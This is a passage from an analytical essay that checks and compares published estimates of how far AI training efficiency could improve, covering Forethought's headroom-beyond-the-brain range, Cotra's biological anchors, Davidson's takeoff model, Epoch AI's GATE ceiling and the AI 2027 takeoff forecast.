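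The size of the allowance for overlap and implausibility is harder to justify. The study originally gave the raw range as 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, but a reader added up the entries and found that the top should be 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the final range at 4 to 10. This doubled the allowance at the top from two orders of magnitude to four, with no new argument for the larger figure. The low end stayed at 4, although overlapping entries would inflate that total as well.

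The low end also depends on how many entries the list divides the possible gains into. Six of the seven entries have a minimum of 3, or about half an order of magnitude, and together they contribute 2.9 of the 3.9 orders of magnitude at the low end. If the authors had split one of those entries into two, each with a minimum of 3, the low end would have risen by about half an order of magnitude with no new evidence about learning.

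Adding up all the lows and all the highs also exaggerates the spread. The total is 4 only if all seven gains are as small as Forethought allows, and 14 only if all are as large as it allows. If the gains are independent, some will usually be high while others are low.

Suppose that the factors are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale (a log-uniform distribution). The average total is then the midpoint of the raw range, 8.9 orders of magnitude. Each factor's variance is the square of its range's width divided by 12, and the seven variances add up to 2.0, so the standard deviation is 1.4. Two-thirds of that variance comes from the factor for too little data. About 90% of outcomes lie between 6.6 and 11.2 orders of magnitude.

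The gains may not be independent. If evolution is very good at designing learners, then the constraints, the differences between people and the flaws in the algorithm would all offer less room for improvement than expected. The people who supplied the estimates may also have been generally too optimistic or too cautious. Either possibility would make the entries tend to be high or low together, which widens the range, as the table shows.

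| How the total is calculated | Centre (OOMs) | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent factors | 8.9 | 1.4 | 6.6 to 11.2 |
| A correlation of 0.3 between every pair | 8.9 | 2.0 | roughly 5.6 to 12.2 |
| All seven rise and fall together | 8.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 to 13.4 |
| Any value from 4 to 10 equally likely | 7.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 to 9.7 |

Correlation changes the spread but leaves the centre at 8.9. Overlap between the entries lowers the centre, which is the main difference between the last row and the others. Forethought's final range has a midpoint of 7. If the factors were independent, the total would be above 7 about nine times in ten and above 10 about a quarter of the time. Anyone who accepts the seven ranges and sees little overlap between them would therefore expect more headroom than Forethought does. Overlap would have to remove about 1.9 orders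 of magnitude, or a factor of 80, to bring the centre down to 7.

### From 4 to 10 to the published totals

Forethought adds the possible improvement beyond the brain to the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between ASARA and human learning. Summing the low ends and the high ends gives a total range of 6 to 16. Its simulation treats every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a 20% chance that the headroom is below 8 orders of magnitude. If the two parts were independent and each was equally likely to take any value in its own range, the chance would be only 8%, because both parts would have to be small.

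A lower estimate of the brain's computing power may increase the room for improvement up to the brain's level while reducing the room beyond it. If a lifetime of human learning takes 10^22 FLOP, the lowest value in Carlsmith's plausible range, the gap between ASARA's 10^28 FLOP training run and the brain is six orders of magnitude instead of four. But a brain that does less computation also wastes less of it on unnecessary synapses, and the smallest run in the Chinchilla calculation still takes 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about nine orders of magnitude below ASARA's run in either case. To the extent that the formula is right, uncertainty about the brain's computing power changes the size of each part of the estimate but has little effect on the total.

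Forethought's March 2025 research note adds Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to its own estimate of 5 for the gap between GPT-6 and human learning. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. According to the note, the true figure could be somewhat higher, because software can also improve in ways other than training efficiency.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares AI progress from better software, better chips and producing more chips. It estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, with 5 needed to reach human learning and about 7 beyond that, though its summary gives the total as about 13.

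| Publication | Up to the brain (OOMs) | Beyond the brain (OOMs) | Total (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March research note | 5 | 4 to 10 | 9 to 15, midpoint 12 |
| *Three Types*, body | 5 | about 7 | about 12 |
| *Three Types*, summary | not given | not given | about 13 |
| August study | 2 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16, midpoint 11 |

The midpoints of 11 and 12 differ because the March publications assume a training run of 10^29 FLOP, while the August study assumes 10^28, which is one order of magnitude closer to the brain. The essay doesn't derive its figure of 13, and its charts and tables all use 12. The 13 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation, since adding 5 to the midpoint of the original raw range of 4 to 12 gives 13, but this is a guess.

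All four totals rely on the same estimate of how much better than the brain learning software could become, so they are not independent evidence for one another. If that estimate is too low by three orders of magnitude, each total is too low by the same amount.

Forethought's *Three Types* equates 13 orders of magnitude of software improvement with about four jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if more effective compute continues to bring the same improvement as before. It estimates that chip technology could add about 6 orders of magnitude and chip production on Earth about 5, so software would provide about half of the improvement available without power stations in space. It doesn't assume that AI would reach the software limit quickly, and one scenario it considers plausible is a burst of software progress that slows after about three orders of magnitude.

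### How well grounded are the figures?

The estimate drew strong criticism when Davidson posted the study online. One reader, who said he had read it twice, found no argument for choosing the range of 4 to 10. He asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth at most a factor of 30 and not 300 or 3 million, and why better data should be worth at most 300 and not 3,000. He wrote that the known laws of physics barely restrict these numbers. He also worried that the equations and thousands of simulated outcomes would make the paper look more rigorous than its inputs justified, especially to people who read only the summary.

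The top of the raw range depends heavily on the choice of upper limits. Replacing 30 with 3 million in the entry for the learning algorithm would raise it by five orders of magnitude, as much as the whole entry for too little data contributes.

Davidson agreed that the figure for the learning algorithm was "especially ungrounded". He explained that this entry covers any improvements missing from the rest of the list. A reviewer had pointed out that there might be some, and omitting them would have biased the estimate downwards. He said he compiled the list by interviewing various people about how learning could become more efficient than the brain's, asking them to guess how large each gain might be, and then having others review the results.

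This method can show whether informed people think learning software could become much better than the brain. Davidson argued that the interviews might have turned up no important improvements, and that he widened his range because they turned up several. But the study doesn't include the individual guesses, so readers can't tell how much the interviewees disagreed or whether one person's opinion set a limit. Interviews are also a weak way to find a maximum, because people can only describe improvements they have thought of, and the largest gains might come from ideas nobody has had yet.

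Davidson rejected the stronger claim that the paper contains no evidence about the limits. He named three entries for which readers can see roughly where the numbers come from: too little data, irrelevant data and variation between people. He also pointed to the comparison between AI training and human learning, which would have implied a much longer or shorter burst of progress if it had come out differently. Finally, he argued that ten orders of magnitude would be a very large gain by the standards of most technologies, and that progress might slow well before the limit. The last point is about how far AI would get and doesn't help to locate the limit.

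Another reader thought the top of the range was too low. He didn't find 14 orders of magnitude extreme, because the question is what arbitrarily advanced technology could achieve, and he noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, so much of that progress might just have been catching up with the brain.

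He then compared the brain with the physical limit on computing. Landauer's principle allows at most about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. In its March note, Forethought assumes that one low-precision operation erases about 10 bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule for ordinary, irreversible computing. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, so the limit is almost six orders of magnitude higher, close to Yudkowsky's factor of half a million.

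The comparison shows that evolution can leave an organ's energy use several orders of magnitude from a physical limit. Like Yudkowsky's figure, it gives no estimate for learning, but it is evidence against assuming the brain is close to optimal just because evolution had a long time to work on it.

Davidson accepted that his range was too narrow. He tried raising the upper limit on improvement beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, which made the most extreme bursts of progress noticeably more likely in the simulation. He called the change reasonable, though it seemed too high to him, and he kept the published range but added several warnings. Forethought's study now says that physical constraints and fundamental improvements to the algorithm are both "plausibly even bigger" than its upper estimates.

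The critics are right that the list can't establish an upper limit, and its own authors think the top of their range could be too low. The list is more useful as an argument that the limit is well above the brain, because only a few of the entries need to be roughly correct for that to be true.

Unexplained guesses account for about half of the raw total at each end of the range. The three entries that Davidson singled out as transparent add up to between 2 and 7 orders of magnitude, and the other four add between 1.9 and 7. With only the transparent entries, and no reduction for overlap, the headroom after ASARA would be about 4 to 13 orders of magnitude instead of 6 to 16. The upper figure of 13 would still include five orders of magnitude from applying a formula for language models to the brain.

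## What ceilings do compute-centric takeoff models assume?

Forethought's range comes from a study of the software feedback loop. Other researchers needed a ceiling as one of many parameters in broader forecasts and gave it less attention. Their default values run from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10^12.

These forecasts are compute-centric, meaning they predict what AI can do from the effective compute used to train it. Davidson set out the assumptions in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, two years before he co-wrote Forethought's study. He assumed that some amount of computation would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the algorithms of 2020, if experts had had a few years to experiment. AGI here means AI that could perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He also assumed that better algorithms only reduce the computation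 required.

A ceiling on software improvement therefore sets a minimum for the physical computation needed to train AGI. If training AGI would have taken 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and software can improve by at most four orders of magnitude, the minimum is 10^32 FLOP. If software can improve by 12 orders of magnitude, the minimum is 10^24 FLOP.

### Cotra's six caps

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra treats the brain as a proof of concept, reasoning that the computation that "trained" the brain should also be enough to train a general intelligence. There are several ways to count that computation, and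 she used six, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation in one human lifetime, and the evolution anchor counts that in all animal brains since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three anchors start from a neural network that has about 3 × 10^14 parameters and runs on about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain.

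These three differ in horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Training compute is proportional to horizon length, so a one-year horizon requires about 30 million times as much as a one-second horizon. Her median estimates for the three range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

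For each anchor, she then assumed how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement and how far it could fall by 2100. The last two columns of the table show when software would reach each cap if her assumed rate held steady and if efficiency instead tripled every year.

| Anchor | Requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Cap (OOMs) | Requirement at the cap (FLOP) | Year of cap, her pace | Year of cap, tripling |
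|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 | 2 | 10^26 | 2043 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 | 2 | 3 × 10^29 | 2040 | 2024 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 3 | 3 × 10^30 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 3 | 3 × 10^31 | 2040 | 2026 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 | 4 | 10^34 | 2047 | 2028 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 | 5 | 10^36 | 2053 | 2030 |

The figures are rounded medians, which is why the short-horizon requirement falls by only 1.5 orders of magnitude under a cap of 2.

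The caps generally rise with the starting requirement, which makes sense because a method that has to repeat evolution's search has more waste to remove than one that already learns roughly as a person does. None of the requirements falls to 10^24 FLOP, about the computation of a human lifetime. Even under the lifetime anchor, software in 2100 would need 100 times that much.

The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's explanation of her assumptions about algorithms. She wrote that she had done very little research on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She started from the 16-month halving time in OpenAI's image-recognition measurements, then assumed slower progress.

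The first was that researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, but they can't directly reduce the cost of training a system that doesn't exist yet. Any saving has to come from methods that people developed for image recognition or language. The second was that halving the cost of a transformative system might require separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. Both are reasons to expect slow progress, but they are weaker evidence of where progress would stop.

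Progress has been much faster than she assumed. Astral Codex Ten compares her forecast of about 30% a year with an estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, that efficiency has roughly tripled every year. At that pace, software would have reached the two lowest caps in 2024 and the next two in 2026. Forethought's assumption of a doubling every three months is also hard to reconcile with a limit reached in 2024.

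The measured gains come from existing AI systems and might not carry over fully to a transformative one, but they suggest that both the caps and the pace were too low. Correcting only the pace in Cotra's model would make two of the six requirements stop falling in 2024.

### Davidson's ceiling at the level of the brain

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model extends Cotra's forecast by letting AI automate a growing share of research and the wider economy. Software progress can then accelerate, so the choice of a ceiling on it matters more. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the model's default ceiling as 10^12.

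Epoch AI explains a figure of this size by comparing Davidson's median estimate for training AGI, 10^36 FLOP, with the 10^24 FLOP of human lifetime learning, a difference of 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson's estimate assumes 2020 algorithms, so the 12 orders of magnitude are counted from 2020.

A ceiling set on this basis allows AI training to become as efficient as human learning, but no more so. Comparing it directly with Forethought's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude understates how cautious it is, because that range starts from much better software and extends well beyond the brain's efficiency.

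The estimate for AGI is even less certain than the estimate for the brain. Open Philanthropy's report uses the same distribution of training requirements as Cotra's, and that distribution spans many orders of magnitude. If AGI would have taken only 10^30 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, the same subtraction gives a ceiling of 10^6. The more compute a forecaster thinks AGI would have taken, the higher the ceiling this method gives.

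Forethought's later assumptions imply a figure lower than 12 orders of magnitude. Under those assumptions, training ASARA with present software would take about 10^31 FLOP. If software improved by about two orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2025, training it with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10^33 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude more than human learning. But ASARA only has to automate AI research, and a system that could do every cognitive task might need more.

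### Epoch AI's default and its three arguments

The parameter table of Epoch AI's GATE sets the default maximum for software at 10^4 times its early 2025 level, with a range from 50 to 10^8 (1.7 to 8 orders of magnitude), but the heading of the explanation below the table gives 10^5. The two also differ on research spending, where the table lists $5 billion a year and the heading $10 billion. Epoch AI uses the $5 billion figure to calculate another parameter, so the table seems the better guide to the model's values, although it also has errors.

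Epoch AI gives three rough arguments for the size of the maximum. One is a calculation for ImageNet, a standard test in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It relies on Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that a network needs at least n × d parameters to fit data smoothly, where n is the number of data points and d is the number of dimensions in which they vary.

Epoch AI sets n to 1,000 (the number of classes) and d to 40, so the network needs 40,000 parameters. It divides each image into about 4,000 patches and assumes that better algorithms could reduce this to 400, for a total of 400,000 patches. At six operations per parameter for each patch, training would take about 10^11 FLOP. Training the leading system Epoch AI uses for comparison took 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which suggests room for more than ten orders of magnitude of improvement.

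This calculation assumes that one image per class is enough. In the original theorem, however, n is the number of examples the network has to fit, and the standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images. With the full set, the numbers of parameters and patches each rise 1,280-fold. The minimum becomes 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, and the possible saving falls to 4.4 orders of magnitude.

An ideal learner might need far fewer photographs than the standard set contains, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily better. But the theorem doesn't determine how many examples a learner needs to classify new images correctly, and six orders of magnitude in the estimate depend on that number. Even a reliable estimate for ImageNet would cover only one narrow task.

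Epoch AI's second argument is Davidson's comparison with the brain, which gives 12 orders of magnitude. Its third is based on the trend in studies of language models and computer vision, which both find that software gained about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly four since 2014. Epoch AI thinks it more likely than not that progress will continue for another four orders of magnitude.

The default of 10^4 matches the lowest of these three results, but the explanation gives no reason for preferring it. The other two results are above the top of the range, 10^8. Epoch AI's reading of the trend also implies that 10^4 is too low as a central estimate. If software has a better than even chance of gaining at least four more orders of magnitude, the median estimate of the maximum gain must be at least four orders of magnitude, and higher if the trend could continue beyond that.

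GATE's ceiling on hardware has a firmer basis than its ceiling on software. Epoch AI starts from an estimate of how much computation conventional chips could ever perform per joule, then assumes cheaper electricity and a ten-year life for each chip. This gives a maximum of 10^23 FLOP per dollar per year, five orders of magnitude above the starting value. The inputs are uncertain, but they describe known physical processes, whereas software has no equivalent of energy per operation from which to calculate a limit.

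### How the ceiling slows progress in GATE

GATE doesn't let software improve at full speed and then stop. It multiplies the growth rate by a limit factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

S is software efficiency, S_0 is its value at the start of 2025, S_max is the ceiling, and I is annual spending on software research. The exponent φ determines how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better, and λ determines how much extra spending helps. Epoch AI sets φ to 0.32 and λ to 0.14, and chooses θ so that efficiency initially grows at 70% a year, which compounds to a doubling roughly every year.

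λ is low because of two kinds of diminishing returns. Research on the chess program Stockfish suggests an exponent of 0.4 for extra researchers, who partly duplicate one another's work. Epoch AI multiplies this by 0.35 because doubling the budget doesn't double useful research labour. Measured by labour alone, the returns to software research are 0.4 / 0.32, or 1.25, close to Forethought's median for r.

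Since S_0 equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and the limit factor is the share of the possible orders of magnitude that remains. After software has gained two orders of magnitude, two of the four remain under a ceiling of 10^4, so the factor is 0.5. Under a ceiling of 10^12, ten of the 12 remain, and the factor is 0.83.

The table applies GATE's formula to both ceilings to show how this affects the pace. It assumes research spending rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so without a ceiling, software would keep growing at 70% a year.

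| Software gain (OOMs) | Factor, 10^4 ceiling | Years to reach | Factor, 10^12 ceiling | Years to reach | Years with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.8 | 0.92 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 9.1 | 0.83 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 18.2 | 0.75 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| 3.5 | 0.13 | 27.4 | 0.71 | 13.6 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 0 | never | 0.67 | 16.0 | 13.2 |

The lower ceiling slows software progress long before efficiency gets close to it. The third order of magnitude of improvement takes about nine years under the 10^4 ceiling and about four under the 10^12 ceiling. Efficiency never quite reaches either ceiling, because its growth rate shrinks in proportion to the distance left.

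Raising spending is an inefficient way to offset this slowdown. With λ at 0.14, doubling the growth rate takes about 140 times as much spending. Under the 10^4 ceiling, that increase would be needed to cancel the limit factor after two orders of magnitude of improvement. Under the 10^12 ceiling, less than four times as much spending would be enough at the same point.

The growing difficulty of research (φ) also slows growth in the model. If spending stayed constant, it would by itself reduce growth from 70% to 16% a year after two orders of magnitude of improvement. The limit factor would reduce growth further, to 13% under the higher ceiling and 8% under the lower one. At that stage, φ has a larger effect than the choice between the two ceilings.

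The factor always starts at 1, so both ceilings fit today's growth rate equally well. After software has improved by one order of magnitude, growth would be 75% of the uncapped rate under one ceiling and 92% under the other. In this model, a modest change in research spending wouldn't explain a gap that large, but researchers don't know θ, φ and λ well enough to tell what the uncapped rate would have been. So growth figures from the next few years are unlikely to show which ceiling is more accurate.

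### Why the defaults differ by eight orders of magnitude

Part of the difference between the 10^4 and 10^12 ceilings comes from their starting dates. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, software improved by about two orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2025. A ceiling of 10^12 counted from 2020 is therefore about 10^10 counted from 2025, which reduces the disagreement from eight orders of magnitude to six.

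| Model | Starting date | Ceiling (OOMs) | Ceiling from early 2025 (OOMs) | Requirement before improvement (FLOP) | Minimum training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2020 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 10^28 to 10^41 | 10^26 to 10^36 |
| Full Takeoff Model | 2020 | 12 | 10 | 10^36 | 10^24 |
| GATE | 2025 | 4 | 4 | 10^36.5 | 10^32.5 |

Most of the remaining difference comes from whether an estimate is based on the past trend or on a comparison with the brain. Epoch AI takes the progress researchers have made so far and projects about as much again. The brain comparison measures the distance to a learner that already exists, whether or not anyone knows how to match it.

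The two figures also belong to models with different purposes. Open Philanthropy's report estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. A ceiling of 10^4 on software improvement would equal that gap, so if any of the improvement came before the 20% mark, software alone could not close it. A ceiling of 10^12 leaves plenty of room and matters mostly for the period after AGI, which the report largely leaves aside.

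Epoch AI built GATE to study how investment, automation and economic output affect one another. In the model, effective compute can grow through better software, more chips, or research that makes new chips better. A low software ceiling makes the economy in such a model depend more on hardware, but it doesn't stop automation.

Epoch AI's maximum also applies only to deep learning, which could justify a lower figure than a comparison with the brain would give. The same reasoning could justify a lower ceiling for Davidson, whose framework also assumes that AGI comes from scaling and improving current methods.

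### Is a ceiling of 10^4 too low?

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's default far too low. In their own forecast, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year at the median, with no increase in training compute, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from software. They see no reason to think humans are near the limits of general intelligence, and they expect an AI at those limits could be at least 1,000 times better than top researchers at choosing experiments.

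This explains why they expect a high ceiling, but it doesn't give an alternative number. Skill at choosing experiments isn't measured in FLOP, and nobody has established how much training efficiency a thousandfold gain in that skill would require or produce.

GATE assumes that training a system able to do every task in the economy takes 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute. Letting the system compute for longer while it works can reduce this by up to 2.5 orders of magnitude, to 10^34 FLOP. With software at its default maximum, training would still take 10^30 FLOP of physical compute, a million times as much as a human lifetime of learning.

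The 10^36.5 figure may be too high. Epoch AI takes it from Cotra, who estimated the requirement for 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 software. If software improved by two orders of magnitude in between, the requirement with the best software deep learning could ever produce falls from 10^30 to 10^28 FLOP, which is 10,000 times the computation of a human lifetime.

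A system that can do every job has to learn much more than one person does, and deep learning may be a wasteful way to learn. But GATE's default treats the waste as permanent, and Epoch AI's arguments don't show that it is. The case for 10^4 is that deep learning has already achieved a gain of that size once, whereas nobody has shown that it can match the brain. That supports 10^4 as a reasonable guess at what researchers could still achieve with familiar kinds of progress, but the parameter represents the most they could ever achieve, and 10^4 is a weak estimate of that.

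In its documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional on the model's assumptions and parameter values, not as its own forecasts. It recommends GATE mainly for studying the general dynamics of automation and calls the numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". Users can change the software ceiling, but only within the published range. Someone who accepts Davidson's comparison with the brain would want a ceiling of about 10^10 relative to 2025 software, which is 100 times the maximum GATE allows.

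## What do scenario forecasts assume about the limits?

Some forecasters estimate how much progress remains in AI without setting an upper limit in orders of magnitude. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company until its systems far surpass people. In the supplement on takeoff speeds, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years human researchers would need to make the same progress without AI, then how much AI would speed up the work.

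### Distance in years of human research

Kokotajlo and Lifland use four milestones. A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as an AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher does all of AI research that well, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

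The forecasters estimate the time between milestones as if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed and nobody could use the new AI. They then divide that time by a progress multiplier, which is how much faster software research goes with AI than without it.

| Step | Human-only years (median) | 80% interval | Progress multiplier, start to end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
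| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 1.5 to 10 | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

The figures in the first row leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. If it isn't, Kokotajlo and Lifland think it would lack either suitable training environments or some scientific advance, and they guess how long people would take to build the environments or make the advance.

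The 19 years come from a formula. Suppose that people have done ten years' worth of research, at the pace of 2025, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and that they need five more years to match the best one. Total research has then grown by half, from 10 to 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that equal steps in ability need equal proportional growth in total research. The step to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice more, from 15 to 33.75, which takes about 19 years. If M is the number of years between matching the median researcher and matching the best, the formula is:

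years needed = T³/100 − T, where T = 10 + M

Because of the cube, a modest change in M makes a large difference. The formula gives 2.3 years if M is 1, 60 if M is 10, and about 390 if M is 25. The 80% interval for M runs from 1 to 25, so uncertainty about this one guess produces almost the whole interval from 2.3 to 380 years.

### A long tail in place of a ceiling

Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same rule to the last step, but they are also unsure how large that step is. Their median estimate is 1.5 times the size of the previous step, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5 times. The table shows the results of their formula for the middle and top of both intervals.

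| M (years) | Size of the last step, relative to the one before | Human-only years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 80 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15,000 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 18,000 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 60 billion |

The published median of 95 differs from the 80 in the first row because it is the median of many random draws, not the result for the median inputs. The 60 billion years in the last row is more than four times the age of the universe.

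The model sets no limit on software progress, but a large enough draw for the years of human-only research needed to reach superintelligence has the same effect. Even if AI speeds up research by a factor that rises from 250 to 2,000, a million years of human research would take about 1,700 calendar years. Any draw above roughly 43,000 years would put superintelligence after 2100, and the 80% interval for its arrival extends past that date. So in at least a tenth of the simulated futures, software research on fixed hardware effectively reaches a limit before superintelligence.

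Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million years is probably too high, though they find it conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically before superintelligence if computing power stopped growing. The size of the tail isn't evidence for such a slowdown, because it comes from raising one very uncertain number to the power of another.

Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate without the tail: 11.5 human-only years for the middle step, with a range from 1.75 to 27. They still expected the step to take about a year of calendar time, compared with four months in the supplement, so they must expect AI to speed up research much less than the supplement assumes.

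This kind of tail gives the chance that progress stalls before a named milestone. It doesn't measure how much further software could improve after superintelligence, because the forecast ends there.

### The case for large headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the improvement to come from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. On a fixed stock of chips, extra coding soon stops helping because everyone is waiting for experiments to finish, and better experiments are a way around that.

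Their evidence about research taste starts with a survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster; Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 beforehand. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times faster.

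Eight friends are a small sample, and they may share the authors' outlook. They also judged their colleagues' skill rather than measuring it, and a researcher who was lucky or had more chips could look more skilled than they are. Even a precise figure would only describe differences among people, and a wide range among people doesn't rule out a limit just above the best of them.

The claim that AI could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people goes much further. If the best researcher's taste in experiments is 3.25 times the median researcher's, a factor of 1,000 is almost six more gaps of that size. The forecast needs about five such gaps, two to reach the superintelligent researcher and three more to reach superintelligence, so a much lower ceiling on taste would undermine it.

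Choosing better from the same set of possible experiments can raise productivity only by a limited amount. If one in 20 of a top researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, an AI that avoided all the failures would be 20 times as productive. To be 1,000 times as productive, it would also have to think of far more informative experiments, or predict results well enough to skip many of them. Both may be possible, but the supplement doesn't show that together they would make an AI 1,000 times as productive.

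Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that returns to skill don't diminish sharply at the top of the human range. They extend the range by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. By this reasoning, the best researcher that human biology allows could be as far above today's best as today's best are above their peers. They guess that the population of a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times better research taste.

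Elsewhere in the supplement, they assume that ability within a company follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. If taste is also lognormal, the guess can be checked. The table shows how much better the best researcher would be if the group were many times larger but had the same distribution of taste. The group sizes are illustrative, and the worldwide rows use Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that the median researcher at a leading company has 3 to 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher anywhere.

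| Group | Best researcher compared with the median | Gain from 1,000 such groups | Gain from a million such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers at one company | 3.25 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 100,000 researchers worldwide, low guess | 10 times | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 100,000 researchers worldwide, high guess | 33 times | 2.9 times | 6.9 times |

A million Earths would produce someone three to seven times better than today's best, so a tenfold gain looks somewhat high. If the starting point is a single company, a tenfold gain would take more than 10^17 companies. A distribution with more extreme outliers would give larger gains. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the argument highly speculative.

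The analogy with Lindy's law is also loose. The rule works when someone observes something at a random point in its lifetime, but the best living researcher isn't a random point in the range of possible minds. Without the analogy, the argument is close to Eth and Davidson's point that humans are unlikely to be at the limit. That supports some headroom but doesn't show whether it is a factor of 2 or 1,000.

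Even if the tenfold guess is right, the remaining factor of 100 has to come from minds unlike ours. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI researchers could vary the system's size, learning algorithm and architecture, and they think designs much more efficient than neural networks probably exist. They refer to inefficiencies in the human brain but don't list them or estimate their size. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

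Forethought estimates the size of such inefficiencies and multiplies the estimates together, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's experience with speed-ups suggests that this method may overestimate the total. When they multiplied separate guesses for the ways a superhuman researcher would accelerate research, they got a 417-fold speed-up, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25, which was close to the results of two other methods. They also cite a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose separate factors multiplied to an average of 14, although their direct answers averaged 5. Forethought's interviewees could have overestimated in the same way.

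### Where would research speed level off?

In *AI 2027*, the progress multiplier keeps rising after superintelligence and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it has to level off somewhere, but say they "did not put much effort into estimating" where. Their best guess is well above 1,000, though they think the story would go basically the same way if it levelled off at 1,000.

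Their own median figures support this. The table shows the time from the first superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, recalculated with different caps on the multiplier. The calculation assumes that the multiplier rises smoothly between milestones until it reaches the cap.

| Highest progress multiplier | Months from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| No cap | 5.5 |
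| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 250 | 8 |
| 100 | 15 |
| 25 | 55 |

A cap of 1,000 delays superintelligence by about three days. The takeoff lasts years only if research speed stops rising soon after AI first matches the best human researchers.

However, these results concern only how fast research goes, not how far it can get. If no software can run a superintelligence on fixed hardware, a higher multiplier only makes progress stall sooner. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year, and AI then makes research 100 times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it reached hard limits.

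Five to ten halvings would be an improvement of 1.5 to 3 orders of magnitude within about five weeks. This is less than GATE's four orders of magnitude, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. The two views are compatible because the example is only an illustration and concerns the cost of matching an old model. New models might still become much more capable even when old abilities can't get much cheaper.

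The multiplier of 1,000,000 is also a poor guide to how much improvement remains. It compares AI with unaided people, so it is infinite for a discovery that people could never have made. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading very large values as a rough average over fields where AI is 1,000 times faster and fields where people would never succeed. Such an average can't be converted into an amount of computation saved.

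### An AI 4,000 times less efficient than the brain

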